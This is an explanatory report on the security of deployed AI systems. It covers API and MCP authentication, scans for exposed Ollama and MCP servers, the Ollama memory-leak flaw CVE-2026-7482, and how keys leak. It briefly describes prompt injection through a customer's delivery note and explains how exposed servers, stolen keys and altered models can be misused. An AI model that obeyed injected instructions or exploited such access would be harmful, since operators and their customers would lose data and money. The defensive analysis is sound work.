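# Exposed AI APIs, user interfaces and weak identity and access management: the risks of deployment and the controls against them

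## How people and programs reach a deployed AI system

An AI model is deployed once people or other programs can send it requests and get answers back. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which programs use to send requests to a service, or through a web page that calls an API for them. Each route needs rules about who may use it and for what. If the rules are missing, or the wrong person holds a valid key, an outsider can run the model at someone else's expense, read what other people have typed into it, or act through the systems connected to it.

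Securing a deployed AI system is mostly ordinary computer security. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, treats deployment as the stage that brings new risks, because the model leaves a controlled setting and connects to outside networks. The guide calls for hardened APIs, strict access controls and isolated environments at that stage.

### The parts of a deployment

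A retailer might run an AI assistant for its customer-service staff. An employee types a question about a customer's parcel and gets an answer a few seconds later.

The lowest layer is the model server, the program that loads the model into memory and runs it. Two well-known free ones are vLLM, common in data centres, and Ollama, common on personal computers. A company that doesn't want to run its own hardware sends requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the server. Either way, the server accepts requests at endpoints, which are network addresses with one job each. One endpoint returns chat replies, another lists the available models, and another may pause the server.

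The employee sees only a web interface with a login page and a text box. A program on the retailer's web server passes the employee's messages to the models, often through an AI gateway, a server that forwards requests to several model providers and stores the keys for them. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, lets a company give every user, team or project a "virtual key" with its own permitted models, budget and rate limit, and it records the cost of each request.

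The assistant also needs the order records, so the retailer runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application that the user sees, the client is the component inside it that manages the connection, and the server is an independent program that provides the tools. A local MCP server runs on the user's own machine, and the host starts it directly. A remote MCP server is a network service and needs the same protection as a website.

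Customers never see the remaining parts of the system. Administrators add models and issue keys through an admin console, which is usually another web page. A database holds accounts, keys and saved conversations. Logs record who called what and when, and often the full text of the exchange, so a stranger who can read the logs may be able to read conversations without access to the model.

### One request, from browser to model and back

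Here is the parcel question again, with the point at which each component should check something.

1. The employee's browser opens the assistant's address and receives a login page. The web server checks a password and, ideally, a second proof such as a code from a phone. It then gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser returns with each later message so that the employee need not log in again.
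2. The employee sends the question. The web server checks the cookie, and also whether this employee may use this assistant at all.
3. The web server forwards the question to the gateway, together with a virtual key that belongs to the web application. In LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* the gateway first looks up the key and its budget, then applies rate limits for the key, the user and the team, and only then chooses a model.
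4. The gateway rewrites the request in the chosen provider's format and attaches the provider's key, which neither the employee nor the web application ever handles. The provider checks that key. If the retailer runs its own model server, that server should check one too.
5. The model has no parcel data, so its reply is a request to use the order look-up tool. The MCP client sends this call to the MCP server with an access token. The MCP server should check that the token is genuine and current, that it was meant for this server, and that it covers this action.
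6. The MCP server queries the order database under an account of its own, and the database checks what that account may read. One of the two should also check whether this particular employee may see this particular customer.
7. The order record goes to the model, the model composes a sentence, and the answer returns along the same route. The gateway writes its spending records and logs after it has sent the reply, and the web server saves the conversation. From then on, everyone who can open the database, the logs or the admin console needs checking as well.

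The employee's identity tends to get lost on the way. The password in step 1 identifies a person, but the provider's key in step 4 identifies only the retailer, and the database account in step 6 identifies only the MCP server. Unless the developers deliberately pass the employee's identity along, systems at the end of the chain can't check what the employee is allowed to do, and an investigator who later reads the database's records will find only the MCP server's name.

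### Passwords, keys, tokens and roles

The checks in that list are either authentication, which checks who or what is making a request, or authorisation, which decides what an authenticated person or program may do. Web servers refuse a request with code 401 when the proof of identity is missing or invalid, and with 403 when the proof is valid but the requester does not have the rights the request needs. Identity and access management (IAM) covers both kinds of check. It consists of the rules and systems that issue identities, grant and remove rights, and record their use.

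People usually log in with a password. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, so someone who has stolen only the password still can't log in. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, includes a full volume on this kind of authentication.

Programs mostly use API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it use a service. The program sends the key with each request, and the service looks it up and usually charges the owner's account. The service generally requires no other proof of identity. Some keys don't expire, such as those for Ollama's paid cloud service, which work until the owner revokes them.

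A key works for anyone who has it because nothing ties it to its owner. Such a credential is called a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. A service could instead make the client prove that it holds a cryptographic key which it never sends, but bearer tokens are simpler, and most AI services accept them. Security then depends on keeping the token secret, in storage and in transit. For this reason, Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address, which servers routinely log, and Ollama tells its customers to keep keys out of browser code, which any visitor can read, and out of source control, the shared archive in which programmers keep their code.

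OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The program asks for permission, the user approves, and an authorisation server issues an access token, which the program presents to the service. The token has a scope, such as reading files but not writing them, and it can expire quickly; the example in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts an hour. A thief can still use a stolen token, but only within its scope and until it expires, which limits the damage.

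MCP builds on OAuth and adds a restriction on where a token works. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and a server to refuse any token that was not issued for it. Without this rule, an attacker who captured a token at one poorly secured server could use it at another. The rule also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it to the next service. That service may then treat the token as already vetted by the MCP server, and its logs may record the wrong identity.

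All of this applies only where an operator has switched it on, because authorisation remains optional in the protocol.

An intermediary can give an attacker access even when every token is valid and no password or key has been stolen. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one such case, called the confused deputy. An MCP server connects many client programs to one outside service and always identifies itself to that service by the same name. When a user approves the connection, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and a code that can be exchanged for access goes to the attacker. The MCP server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client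 separately before it passes anything on.

A program can also identify itself through a cloud role, a named set of permissions that a cloud customer attaches to a rented machine. A program on that machine requests temporary credentials from an internal address, the metadata service, so programmers don't have to put a key in the code. However, the metadata service answers requests from the machine regardless of who prompted them. If an attacker can make a program on the machine fetch a web address of the attacker's choosing, which is called server-side request forgery, the program may fetch the role's credentials and leak them. This matters for AI systems because model servers and MCP clients routinely fetch addresses, for instance when a user submits a link to an image.

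The web application's virtual key, the MCP server's database account and the cloud role are all machine identities, which are accounts, roles or keys used by a program rather than a person. They need different handling from people's accounts because no one is there to approve a login on a phone. Under MCP's rules, for example, a client that acts for a user and lacks a right should ask the user for it, while a client that acts on its own behalf may abandon the request.

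Least privilege limits the harm from any stolen identity by giving each person or program only the rights its task needs. If the retailer's MCP server can read orders but can't issue refunds, a thief who takes over its account can't issue refunds either. *Gateway Overview*, the manual of another open-source gateway, contrasts a master key, which gives access to every feature, with virtual keys that an administrator can limit, set to expire and revoke. The master key is less work, so it is tempting to use it everywhere.

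Access checks can also be lost when a system fails open, meaning that it responds to a fault by letting everyone in instead of no one. Suppose the retailer's gateway loses contact with the database it uses to look up keys. It can refuse all requests until the database returns, which stops the assistant from working, or it can let them all through. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the second choice to a wish to keep things running and reduce support costs. It gives the example of some older network switches, which send all traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's, when their address table overflows. Administrators, meanwhile, still believe the restriction is in place.

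A large gateway runs as several copies that share their usage counts through a common store. Without that store, according to LiteLLM's *Production rollout*, each copy enforces budgets and rate limits independently. Four copies, each with a limit of 100 requests a minute, could then let through as many as 400.

### How a private service becomes public

A computer has several network addresses. Only programs on the same machine can connect to its loopback address. Devices on the office or home network can connect to others, and one may be reachable from the internet. When a server program starts, it "binds" to an address, meaning it listens for requests there. It can also bind to all the addresses together. MITRE's *Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address* lists this as a weakness in itself, because the developer may have intended the service for one network but has opened it to every network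 the machine is on.

By default, Ollama listens only on the loopback address, and its local API needs no login. The lack of a login suits that default because only programs on the owner's computer can call the API. But a single setting changes the address, and people have good reasons to change it. They may want to use the model from a laptop in the next room, or they may run Ollama in a container, an isolated environment that other machines can't reach if the program inside listens only on its own loopback address. Changing the setting lets other machines connect without adding a login. A proxy or a tunnelling service, which relays traffic from a public web address to a private machine, has the same effect even if Ollama's own setting never changes.

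A service that listens on all addresses may still be unreachable from the internet, because a firewall or home router often blocks outside traffic. The service's safety then depends on a device that someone else may configure and that the person who started the model server may never have checked.

In this report, a service is exposed if people can reach it from the public internet, whether or not it requires a login. It is open if they can use it without a login. A provider's commercial API is exposed on purpose but isn't open.

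Some servers are only partly open, which is harder to notice. vLLM's *Security* warns that its API key protects only endpoints whose addresses start with certain prefixes. Other endpoints on the same server accept requests from anyone who can reach them. Several of these also run the model, and others can pause it, abort work in progress or change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. An operator who sets a key, tries the main chat endpoint without it and is refused could reasonably conclude that the whole server is protected. vLLM also relies on a component for communication between machines that listens on all addresses by default and has no access checks. Its makers chose this deliberately because they built it for private networks.

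MCP has also moved from use on one machine to use across many. Its first version did not require authentication for remote servers, which Zhou and colleagues connect with its origins as a tool for local use. Each later revision has added to the security rules. The July 2026 revision also makes remote servers easier to run. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) presents a design that works on ordinary web infrastructure, without the special session handling that earlier versions needed. This is good engineering, but it also reduces the effort needed to put a home-made tool server on the internet.

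An obscure address also offers little protection. A website that uses encryption needs a certificate, a signed file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the real owner of the name. To catch authorities that issue certificates to impostors, browser makers such as Google require every new certificate to appear in a public log. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis point out in *Uninvited Guests* that these logs also reveal new websites as they appear, including ones that no outsider could have guessed. If the retailer's developers put a trial version of the assistant on a new subdomain, its name will appear in the log even if they tell nobody.

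Automated programs read Certificate Transparency logs as new entries are added. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) documented scans of domain names within minutes of their certificates being issued. Kondracki and colleagues obtained certificates for random names that they had published nowhere else, so any visitor must have found the names through the logs. Some of those visitors tried to log in to other services on the same machines. A log entry does no harm to a site with a working login, but a developer who plans to add one later may have only minutes before the site is scanned.

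### An open door and a misused key

The evidence on exposed AI systems shows two recurring failures. In the first, a model server, tool server, database or admin page accepts requests from anyone who finds it, without authentication. In the second, authentication works, but someone who shouldn't have a valid credential holds one, or the credential grants too many rights. The credential may have leaked in published code, a former contractor may still have it, or an employee may have one with full access for a job that needed only limited access.

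An AI service left open to the internet without a login is easier to detect than a misused API key. Outsiders can find the open service by sending it requests, without the owner's help. They can rarely detect a misused key, and the key's owner may not notice either, because the service records a valid request from a paying customer. The owner may learn of the misuse from the bill. A firewall rule or a login requirement can protect an open service, but neither stops someone with a valid key. The key's owner has to notice the misuse, revoke the key and work out what it gave access to.

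An exposed interface often leads to compromised credentials. For example, an admin page without a login may display stored provider keys, and anyone who copies them can keep using them after the owner closes the page.

### What AI adds to ordinary web security

The security foundation OWASP describes AI security as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme. That seems right for access, although four things change.

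Every call to a model costs money, because the answer takes time on expensive processors and providers charge by the amount of text. One request can also ask for many separate answers, up to 16,384 in vLLM unless the operator lowers the cap. Access to a model is therefore worth stealing even when there is no data behind it. Using someone else's paid or self-hosted language model without permission is called LLMjacking. Thieves have long taken over cloud machines in a similar way to mine cryptocurrency, but a leaked model key is easier to use than a hijacked machine.

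Gateways store many keys in one place, which improves daily control. Developers get limited virtual keys and never see the real ones, and an administrator can revoke one virtual key without disturbing the rest. But a break-in at the gateway can expose the company's access to every provider at once, along with its list of tool servers. LiteLLM encrypts the stored credentials under a single key. This helps against a thief who copies only the database, but much less against one who controls the running gateway, which has to decrypt the credentials to use them.

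People can ask a model with tools, in plain language, to take actions or disclose information. Conventional programs keep instructions and data apart, at least in principle, while a language model receives both as text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in something the model will read. In the retailer's case, a customer might write them in a delivery note. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* lists three conditions for such an attack to leak data: the attacker can get text in front of the model, the model can reach sensitive information, and it can send information out. The retailer's assistant meets the first two by design.

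OWASP also notes that developers of such systems tend to rely on the model for access control, by stating in its instructions who may see what. A cleverly worded request can override those instructions, so the check in step 6 above has to be in the database or the MCP server, where the wording of a request cannot change it. OWASP therefore applies least privilege to the model itself.

For some models, restricting access is itself a safety measure. A developer may limit a model to vetted users because others could misuse it, and a stolen key bypasses that limit. Enforcing usage rules also depends on identity. A provider can suspend an account for abuse, but if the abuser used someone else's key, the victim is suspended instead. The weights need the tightest control because a provider can revoke a stolen key but not a stolen copy of the weights. RAND recommends encrypting the weights and restricting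 access by role, since a thief can replicate the model and an intruder who alters the weights can change how it behaves.

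## Internet scans for open model servers and tool servers

An internet scan sends connection requests to a very large number of addresses and records which ones reply. Each request goes to a port, one of 65,535 numbered channels on a machine. Every server program listens on at least one port, and most have a default that users seldom change. IPv4, the older address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a fast scanner can try one port on all of them in under an hour.

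A reply from a port shows only that some program is listening there. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check whether that program is an AI service. The scanner first looks for machines that accept connections on the default port of a known AI program. It then requests a page and compares the reply with known features of that program, such as a fixed greeting, a page title or a header. Finally, it requests something that only a model server would have, usually the list of installed models. An address counts as an exposed model server only if it passes all of these checks.

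Few researchers scan the whole internet themselves. Companies such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA scan it continuously and sell searchable records of the results, but some records are outdated or wrong. When Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and FOFA for MCP servers, they found 28,715 candidate addresses, but only 7,973 completed an MCP handshake. The rest had gone offline, didn't respond, or had never been MCP servers.

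Scans can also misidentify servers by relying on misleading headers. When Cisco searched for exposed Ollama servers in September 2025, it treated a header naming Uvicorn, a Python web server, as a supporting sign of Ollama. But Ollama is written in Go, not Python, and doesn't use Uvicorn. A machine that answers on Ollama's port with that header is more likely to be running a proxy in front of Ollama or a program that imitates Ollama.

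Every search also misses some servers. Cisco looked at default ports, but Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found over a quarter of Ollama servers on other ports. The security engineer Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, searched certificate logs for subdomains whose names suggested AI. This search found about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services, but it missed any machine without a domain name. IPv6, the newer address system, is too large to scan in full, so Xie and colleagues picked out promising parts of it. They examined 281.9 million devices and confirmed one exposed Ollama server. Most of those devices were routers and similar equipment, which rarely run language models, so the result is not evidence that exposed servers are rare.

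### What researchers will and won't test

Reading a server's greeting does no harm, but sending a prompt uses the owner's processor, and the reply may contain private information. Cisco says it used Shodan's records to avoid probing machines that may be badly secured, but it then sent each one a simple sum and checked the answer. Marr sent only the word "Hello". Some of the replies came from systems apparently built to process medical data, and Marr stopped there on moral grounds. Censys asked each model for its purpose and its prompt, which can reveal the operator's private instructions.

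Ollama's API also lets callers download, create and delete models. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the security blog insecurestack, tested deletion only on the author's own machine, where the server removed a model without requiring a credential. Testing this on a stranger's server would be unethical, so the claim that thousands of others would behave the same way is an inference from the fact that they run the same software.

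Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, report that 28% of the Ollama servers they sampled responded at the deletion endpoint. They state that they sent only read-only requests, so the 28% can't be a rate of successful deletions. Some of those responses may have been error messages.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also tested whether the tools on MCP servers would pass hostile input to a database or fetch internal addresses. Padilla inferred the outcome from the size or timing of the reply to avoid reading anyone's data. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds normally, when Padilla directed its tool at the cloud metadata service, which hands out a rented machine's credentials. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service. The delay suggests that the server attempted a connection, but a working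 metadata service usually answers within milliseconds, so something may have blocked it. Reading the reply would have settled the matter, but it might have contained someone's credentials.

### Ten months of Ollama scans

*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, gives the fullest account of exposed Ollama servers. Over 293 days, the scanners found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries and recorded 7.23 million observations, each a single sighting of one host.

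About 23,000 hosts, or 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts exactly once, and those hosts produced less than 1% of the observations. The total of 175,108 hosts therefore includes both servers that ran for most of a year and servers that were visible for perhaps an afternoon. It may also count some machines more than once, because internet providers often change the address of a home connection, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address will then record one home computer as several short-lived hosts.

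The breakdown of hosts by network depends on how the networks are classified. By type, 56% of hosts are on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By broader tier, 32% are on telecom and residential networks and another 32% are on those of the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% fit no category, depending on the method. The network affects how easily a server can be closed. A cloud company can identify its customer and switch off a machine, but there may be nobody with the authority to do that to a computer in someone's home.

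### Why the counts range from 1,139 to 300,000

The highest published count of exposed Ollama servers is more than 250 times the lowest. It comes from *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory by the security company Cyera about a flaw in Ollama.

| Source | Date | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Services listed by FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Servers found through Shodan, mainly by default port and greeting | 1,139 |
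| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts on one day, all ports | 21,100, or about 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Hosts that Shodan labels as Ollama | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimated internet-facing servers | About 300,000 |

The different periods the studies cover can explain the largest gap between their counts. Censys counted the hosts present on one day, while SentinelLABS counted everything that appeared over 293 days. The 7.23 million SentinelLABS observations average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host roughly once a day, that is close to the 21,100 hosts Censys found, so the two studies could describe the same population.

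Censys then halved its count by removing every host with more than 45 services, because a machine that appears to offer fifty unrelated services is probably a honeypot, a decoy server set up to record attacks. Over 50% of the hosts it had counted were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of those Amazon hosts ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, the next largest hosting company in the comparison, no host ran more than 26. The cut-off is crude, since it keeps any decoy that imitates only Ollama and may discard a few real servers that run many services. Even so, about 10,600 is the best-supported estimate of how many real Ollama servers were reachable on a given day in late 2025.

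Cisco's count is from the same month and is about a tenth of that, so it must have missed most of the servers. insecurestack uses it as the starting point for a 22-fold rise in seven months. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama and argues that this can't account for all of the growth, but better detection may account for nearly all of it. Cisco describes matching a default port and a word in the server's greeting, while insecurestack searched for Shodan's own product label. The later count of 25,000 is about a fifth higher than Censys's unfiltered 21,100, and even that comparison is between two different search engines.

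The FOFA figure is harder to explain. Hou and colleagues counted services, so a machine reached through many web addresses could be counted many times. In their data for all AI programs, 6,206 services under a single domain name came from two IP addresses. They attribute such clusters to ready-made installation images, though by Censys's reasoning some could be decoys. Stale records can't be the main cause, because about 80% of the Ollama services they sampled responded. Part of the gap between 155,423 in April and 21,100 in September remains unexplained.

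Cyera's estimate is closer to FOFA's listings and the ten-month total than to any one-day count. It is best read as an upper estimate of how many addresses a flaw might have affected, and the difference between it and the 10,600 is not a measure of growth.

### Exposed servers and open ones

These counts include all exposed servers, whether or not they are open. For Ollama, the number of open servers should be close to the number exposed, because only something placed in front of it, such as a proxy, can add a login. But published figures for the share of exposed Ollama servers that are open range from 15% to 80%.

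The researchers tested different things. Censys got an answer to at least one of its two questions from about 1,500 of 10,600 servers, or roughly 15%. Cisco got an answer from 214 of 1,139 servers, or 18.8%, and reports that the rest were reachable without a login but had no model running. Those servers were also open, since a stranger could have installed a model on them.

Marr prompted some 5,200 servers that had listed a model, and 1,652 of them (31%) answered the prompt "Hello". This is the result people quote most often as the share of servers without a login, but every server Marr prompted had already listed its models without requiring one. The other 69% weren't necessarily protected, since some may have been too slow or unable to load the model. Others may have been behind a proxy that guards the chat endpoint but leaves the model list readable. The 31% is therefore a minimum for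 the share of servers that a stranger could use at once.

Marr also compares the 31% with Cisco's figure of about 18% and concludes that the problem is growing. The comparison doesn't show this, because Cisco divided by all the servers it found, including the large majority without a model, while Marr left such servers out of the test. The same set of servers could therefore have produced both percentages.

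Hou and colleagues' scan is the earlier baseline and covers the widest range of software. In April 2025 they used FOFA to find 320,102 services running 15 AI-related programs. They collected 158 endpoints from the programs' manuals, then sent requests without credentials to a random sample of services for each of 13 programs. Each sample was sized for a 5% margin of error. They left out the other two programs because those have no standard API to test. In the Ollama sample, 309 of 384 servers (80%) responded to at least one kind of request. About 75% listed their models, and 57% responded at text-generation endpoints.

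Unlike Ollama servers, exposed installations of Open WebUI, a chat interface, almost always required a login. Hou and colleagues found 37,242 of them, and only 2 of the 381 they sampled responded without a login. Marr, using a different method about a year later, found 24 open among more than 12,000. Open WebUI requires a login unless the operator turns it off, while Ollama doesn't require one. Many of the same people install both, so the contrast is good evidence that defaults matter more than how careful operators are.

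Most of the remaining programs had rates between these extremes: 16% for Gradio, a toolkit for sharing demonstrations, 14% for the programming environment Jupyter Notebook, and under 3% for vLLM. The low rates should be read with some caution, because a scan also gets no useful response from a service it has misidentified. Hou and colleagues identified vLLM by page title and port, which is weak evidence for a program that mostly handles requests from other programs.

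Applying each program's rate to its number of exposed services gives about 133,000 responding services in total, about 94% of them running Ollama. The openness problem among the 320,102 exposed AI services is therefore concentrated in one program and much smaller in the dozen others. Requiring a login doesn't remove all the risk, because over 40% of the services used unencrypted connections, on which anyone able to watch the traffic can read a password or key.

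Even a small number of open servers can pose a serious risk. Marr found 92 open installations of Flowise, a program for building AI agents from ready-made blocks, among more than 2,650 exposed ones. One of the 92 showed all of a chatbot company's workflows and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but a visitor could still have used the connected tools that rely on them.

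### How CVE-2026-7482 exposed secrets in memory

In May 2026 Cyera published details of CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama that put more than computing time at risk on an open server. Cyera rates its severity at 9.1 out of 10.

Ollama accepts model files from users and can convert them to a more compact form. Each file starts with a description of its contents, including where each block of numbers begins and how long it is. Affected versions didn't check this description against the file's real length, so an attacker could submit a file whose description overstated its size. During the conversion, the server read past the end of the file's data and copied whatever else was in that part of its memory into the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's upload function to send the new model to a registry they controlled and examine its contents there.

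According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the leaked memory may include API keys, system prompts, other current users' conversations and environment variables, which are settings where programmers often store passwords. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither of the functions involved requires a login in the official distribution of Ollama. An outsider needed only three requests to exploit the flaw on an open server, but it would have been of little use against a server that accepts connections only from its own machine.

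Ollama had fixed the problem in version 0.17.1, which *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates to 25 February, almost ten weeks before the disclosure. Servers whose owners had updated by May were safe from this attack, so not all of the 300,000 exposed servers Cyera reported were vulnerable. Owners who hadn't updated may not have known it was urgent. Updating also doesn't revoke a key that someone has already stolen.

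The update doesn't close an open server either. insecurestack argues that strangers can change the models on an exposed Ollama server as well as read or use them, and that most coverage considers only reading and use. Strangers can delete models, fill the disk with new ones, or create a model with their own instructions. If the owner's applications then use the altered model, its answers follow the stranger's instructions, and the owner may have no reason to check it.

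### Are most of these hobby machines?

Many of the hosts look like home computers or forgotten experiments with small models, and the evidence for this is good, so there is reason to doubt that the counts matter even if they are accurate. Over a third of the hosts appeared only once in ten months. In Censys's snapshot, about 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary gaming computer. In insecurestack's sample of 254 servers in the EU, one of the three most common models had 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Only 8% to 12% of the sampled servers had a model loaded in memory when checked.

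insecurestack also reports 30 installations using number formats that it says need data-centre processors, and takes them as proof of expensive hardware. That inference is shaky. OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, uses one of those formats and runs on a good home computer.

SentinelLABS has better evidence for a more serious group of 5,000 hosts, which combine high capability with an average uptime of 87% and were running 1.8 models on average. Home computers that people switch off at night aren't reachable that often. Hosts at smaller cloud companies were persistent and often had a model running, while those on home and telecom networks stored more models but ran them less. An attacker could use a steady server with a modest model to write spam or phishing messages in bulk while the owner pays for the electricity.

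Model size can mislead in the other direction too, since an Ollama server can pass requests on to a large commercial model. Marr found 518 of these models, from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if the server is an old laptop, a stranger could use it to run a frontier model on someone else's account.

Over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's data advertised tool use, and 38% advertised only tool use and text generation. In Ollama, the tool-use label means that a model can write a request for a tool. The program that sent the prompt has to carry out the request, as the MCP client did in the retailer's case. A stranger who prompts such a model gets the request back, and nothing happens on the owner's systems unless some other program there acts on it. Many popular models have this ability, so the 48% largely reflects which models people download. SentinelLABS describes these hosts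 as systems connected to outside software and considers tool use combined with missing logins the most severe risk in its data, but the label alone does not show that such a connection exists.

Some of these servers surely belong to larger systems. One reply to Marr's "Hello" described the model as an assistant that could help with a company's cloud management and automated workflows. That description is weak evidence, but somebody had presumably written instructions giving the model this role. The open Flowise installations are stronger evidence because their tools were visible, and some of those tools could write files or run code.

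A persistent host may also be a honeypot, since honeypots stay online continuously. Censys attributed half of its one-day count to suspected honeypots. SentinelLABS does not describe removing them, so some of its 23,000 persistent hosts may be honeypots run by other researchers.

The sceptic is right about the typical host, but the risk is concentrated in a smaller group of steady, capable servers, probably a few thousand. A scan can't narrow this down much further, because it can't identify a machine's owner or purpose. As insecurestack points out, a student's project and a service that handles customer data for a regulated company can look exactly the same from outside. A scan also can't show whether attackers use these machines, but decoy servers are designed to find that out.

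### Tool servers and the missing OAuth

Unlike model servers, MCP servers carry out tool calls themselves, so a stranger who can call an open one may be able to read data it can access or take actions through it.

Tool servers are harder to find than model servers because they have no default port. Zhou and colleagues sent a handshake to each candidate address. They manually checked 100 of the servers that passed and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 40.55% required no authentication to use their tools, 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

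Some servers without a login are meant to be public, such as those that search published documentation. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers but didn't report its size. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that its operators had intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Although the 40.55% figure is a sound measure of how many servers lack a login, it is therefore a poor measure of harm. Nobody has yet published the share of open servers that hold something worth protecting.

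Padilla reports a much higher rate from July 2026, with 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Padilla drew candidates from eleven sources, including certificate logs, software registries and search engines, and confirmed 640 distinct servers over four rounds. Servers that require a fixed token or an API key also lack OAuth, so Padilla is wrong to later call the 91.8% a rate of "unauthenticated servers". If Zhou and colleagues' data were also counted by lack of OAuth, the figure would be about 70%.

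Padilla does not say how many of the 380 servers without OAuth had some other login, only that most of the audited servers used either nothing or a fixed token. In one of the four rounds, on 21 July, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) accepted tool calls with no credential. If the same share held among the 414 audited servers, about 95 would have been fully open, and about 285 of those without OAuth would have had another kind of check. This estimate is rough because the two groups only partly overlap. Some of those checks were also worthless, because the fixed tokens in the cases Padilla reported to developers were often predictable or empty.

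Padilla's selection of servers probably inflated the 91.8% figure. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it accepted the opening handshake, and excluded servers that returned an authentication error at that point. A properly protected OAuth server normally refuses a client without a token. The method therefore tends to exclude servers that use OAuth well, and few of the remaining servers use it.

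Across the 640 servers, Padilla found 687 tools that required no login and had names or descriptions indicating that they run operating-system commands. This finding doesn't depend on OAuth. Because one server can offer many tools, the count doesn't show how many servers had them. Padilla identified these tools mainly from the servers' descriptions and sent only harmless test commands. Even a fraction of the 687 would be serious, since a stranger who can run commands on a machine effectively controls it. The audit also led to 68 vulnerability reports. When Padilla wrote, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give developers time to fix the vulnerabilities.

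Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers who put up servers for short experiments. That is plausible, but the scan may also have been inconsistent. Between the second and third rounds, also three days apart, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 while the number of candidates grew by only 13%. Servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared less often, with 9 of 41 (22%) gone. An owner may have taken a server down before a warning arrives, and the same faulty code can reappear at a new address.

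A server that uses OAuth may still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and, after checking every automated alert by hand, found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new client program register without an administrator. This is convenient when thousands of programs may want to connect, but many servers accepted any return address given at registration. An attacker could register a program with their own return address and persuade a user to approve it, and the server would then send the attacker the code that grants access.

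These 119 servers came from an initial set of 2,428 OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues kept the 1,118 that advertised self-registration, because they couldn't test the others automatically, and then removed duplicates and servers that failed to respond properly. They also dropped 316 because strict company access controls blocked testing. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore applies to servers that let a stranger's program register, and the test excluded the servers most likely to have done better.

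## Measurements of leaked keys and of apps that give away model access

Internet scans can't show whether a stranger holds a valid key, so researchers search for leaked keys directly, often in places that anyone can read.

### How keys leak

Many leaks start when a programmer types a key into a program to get it working quickly, then publishes the program on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The key stays available even if the programmer deletes it from the next version, because GitHub keeps the earlier ones. Keys in configuration files leak in the same way. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report by a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, setup guides for popular MCP servers often tell users to put keys in a file that then goes online with the rest of the project.

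A website can publish a key even when its source code contains none. Before a site goes live, a build tool usually packs its scripts into one large file, called a bundle, which every visitor's browser downloads. The source code may refer to a key only by name, while the value stays on the developer's machine, but if the settings are wrong, the tool replaces the name with the value in the bundle. In *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), one developer reported mistakenly giving a private key a name starting with "PUBLIC", which caused the build tool to publish the key.

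People also paste keys into chatbots along with code they want help with. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2026) searched 82,843 conversations that contained code, drawn from a public collection of ChatGPT chats recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. It found 34 distinct keys that users had supplied, and some were still in use.

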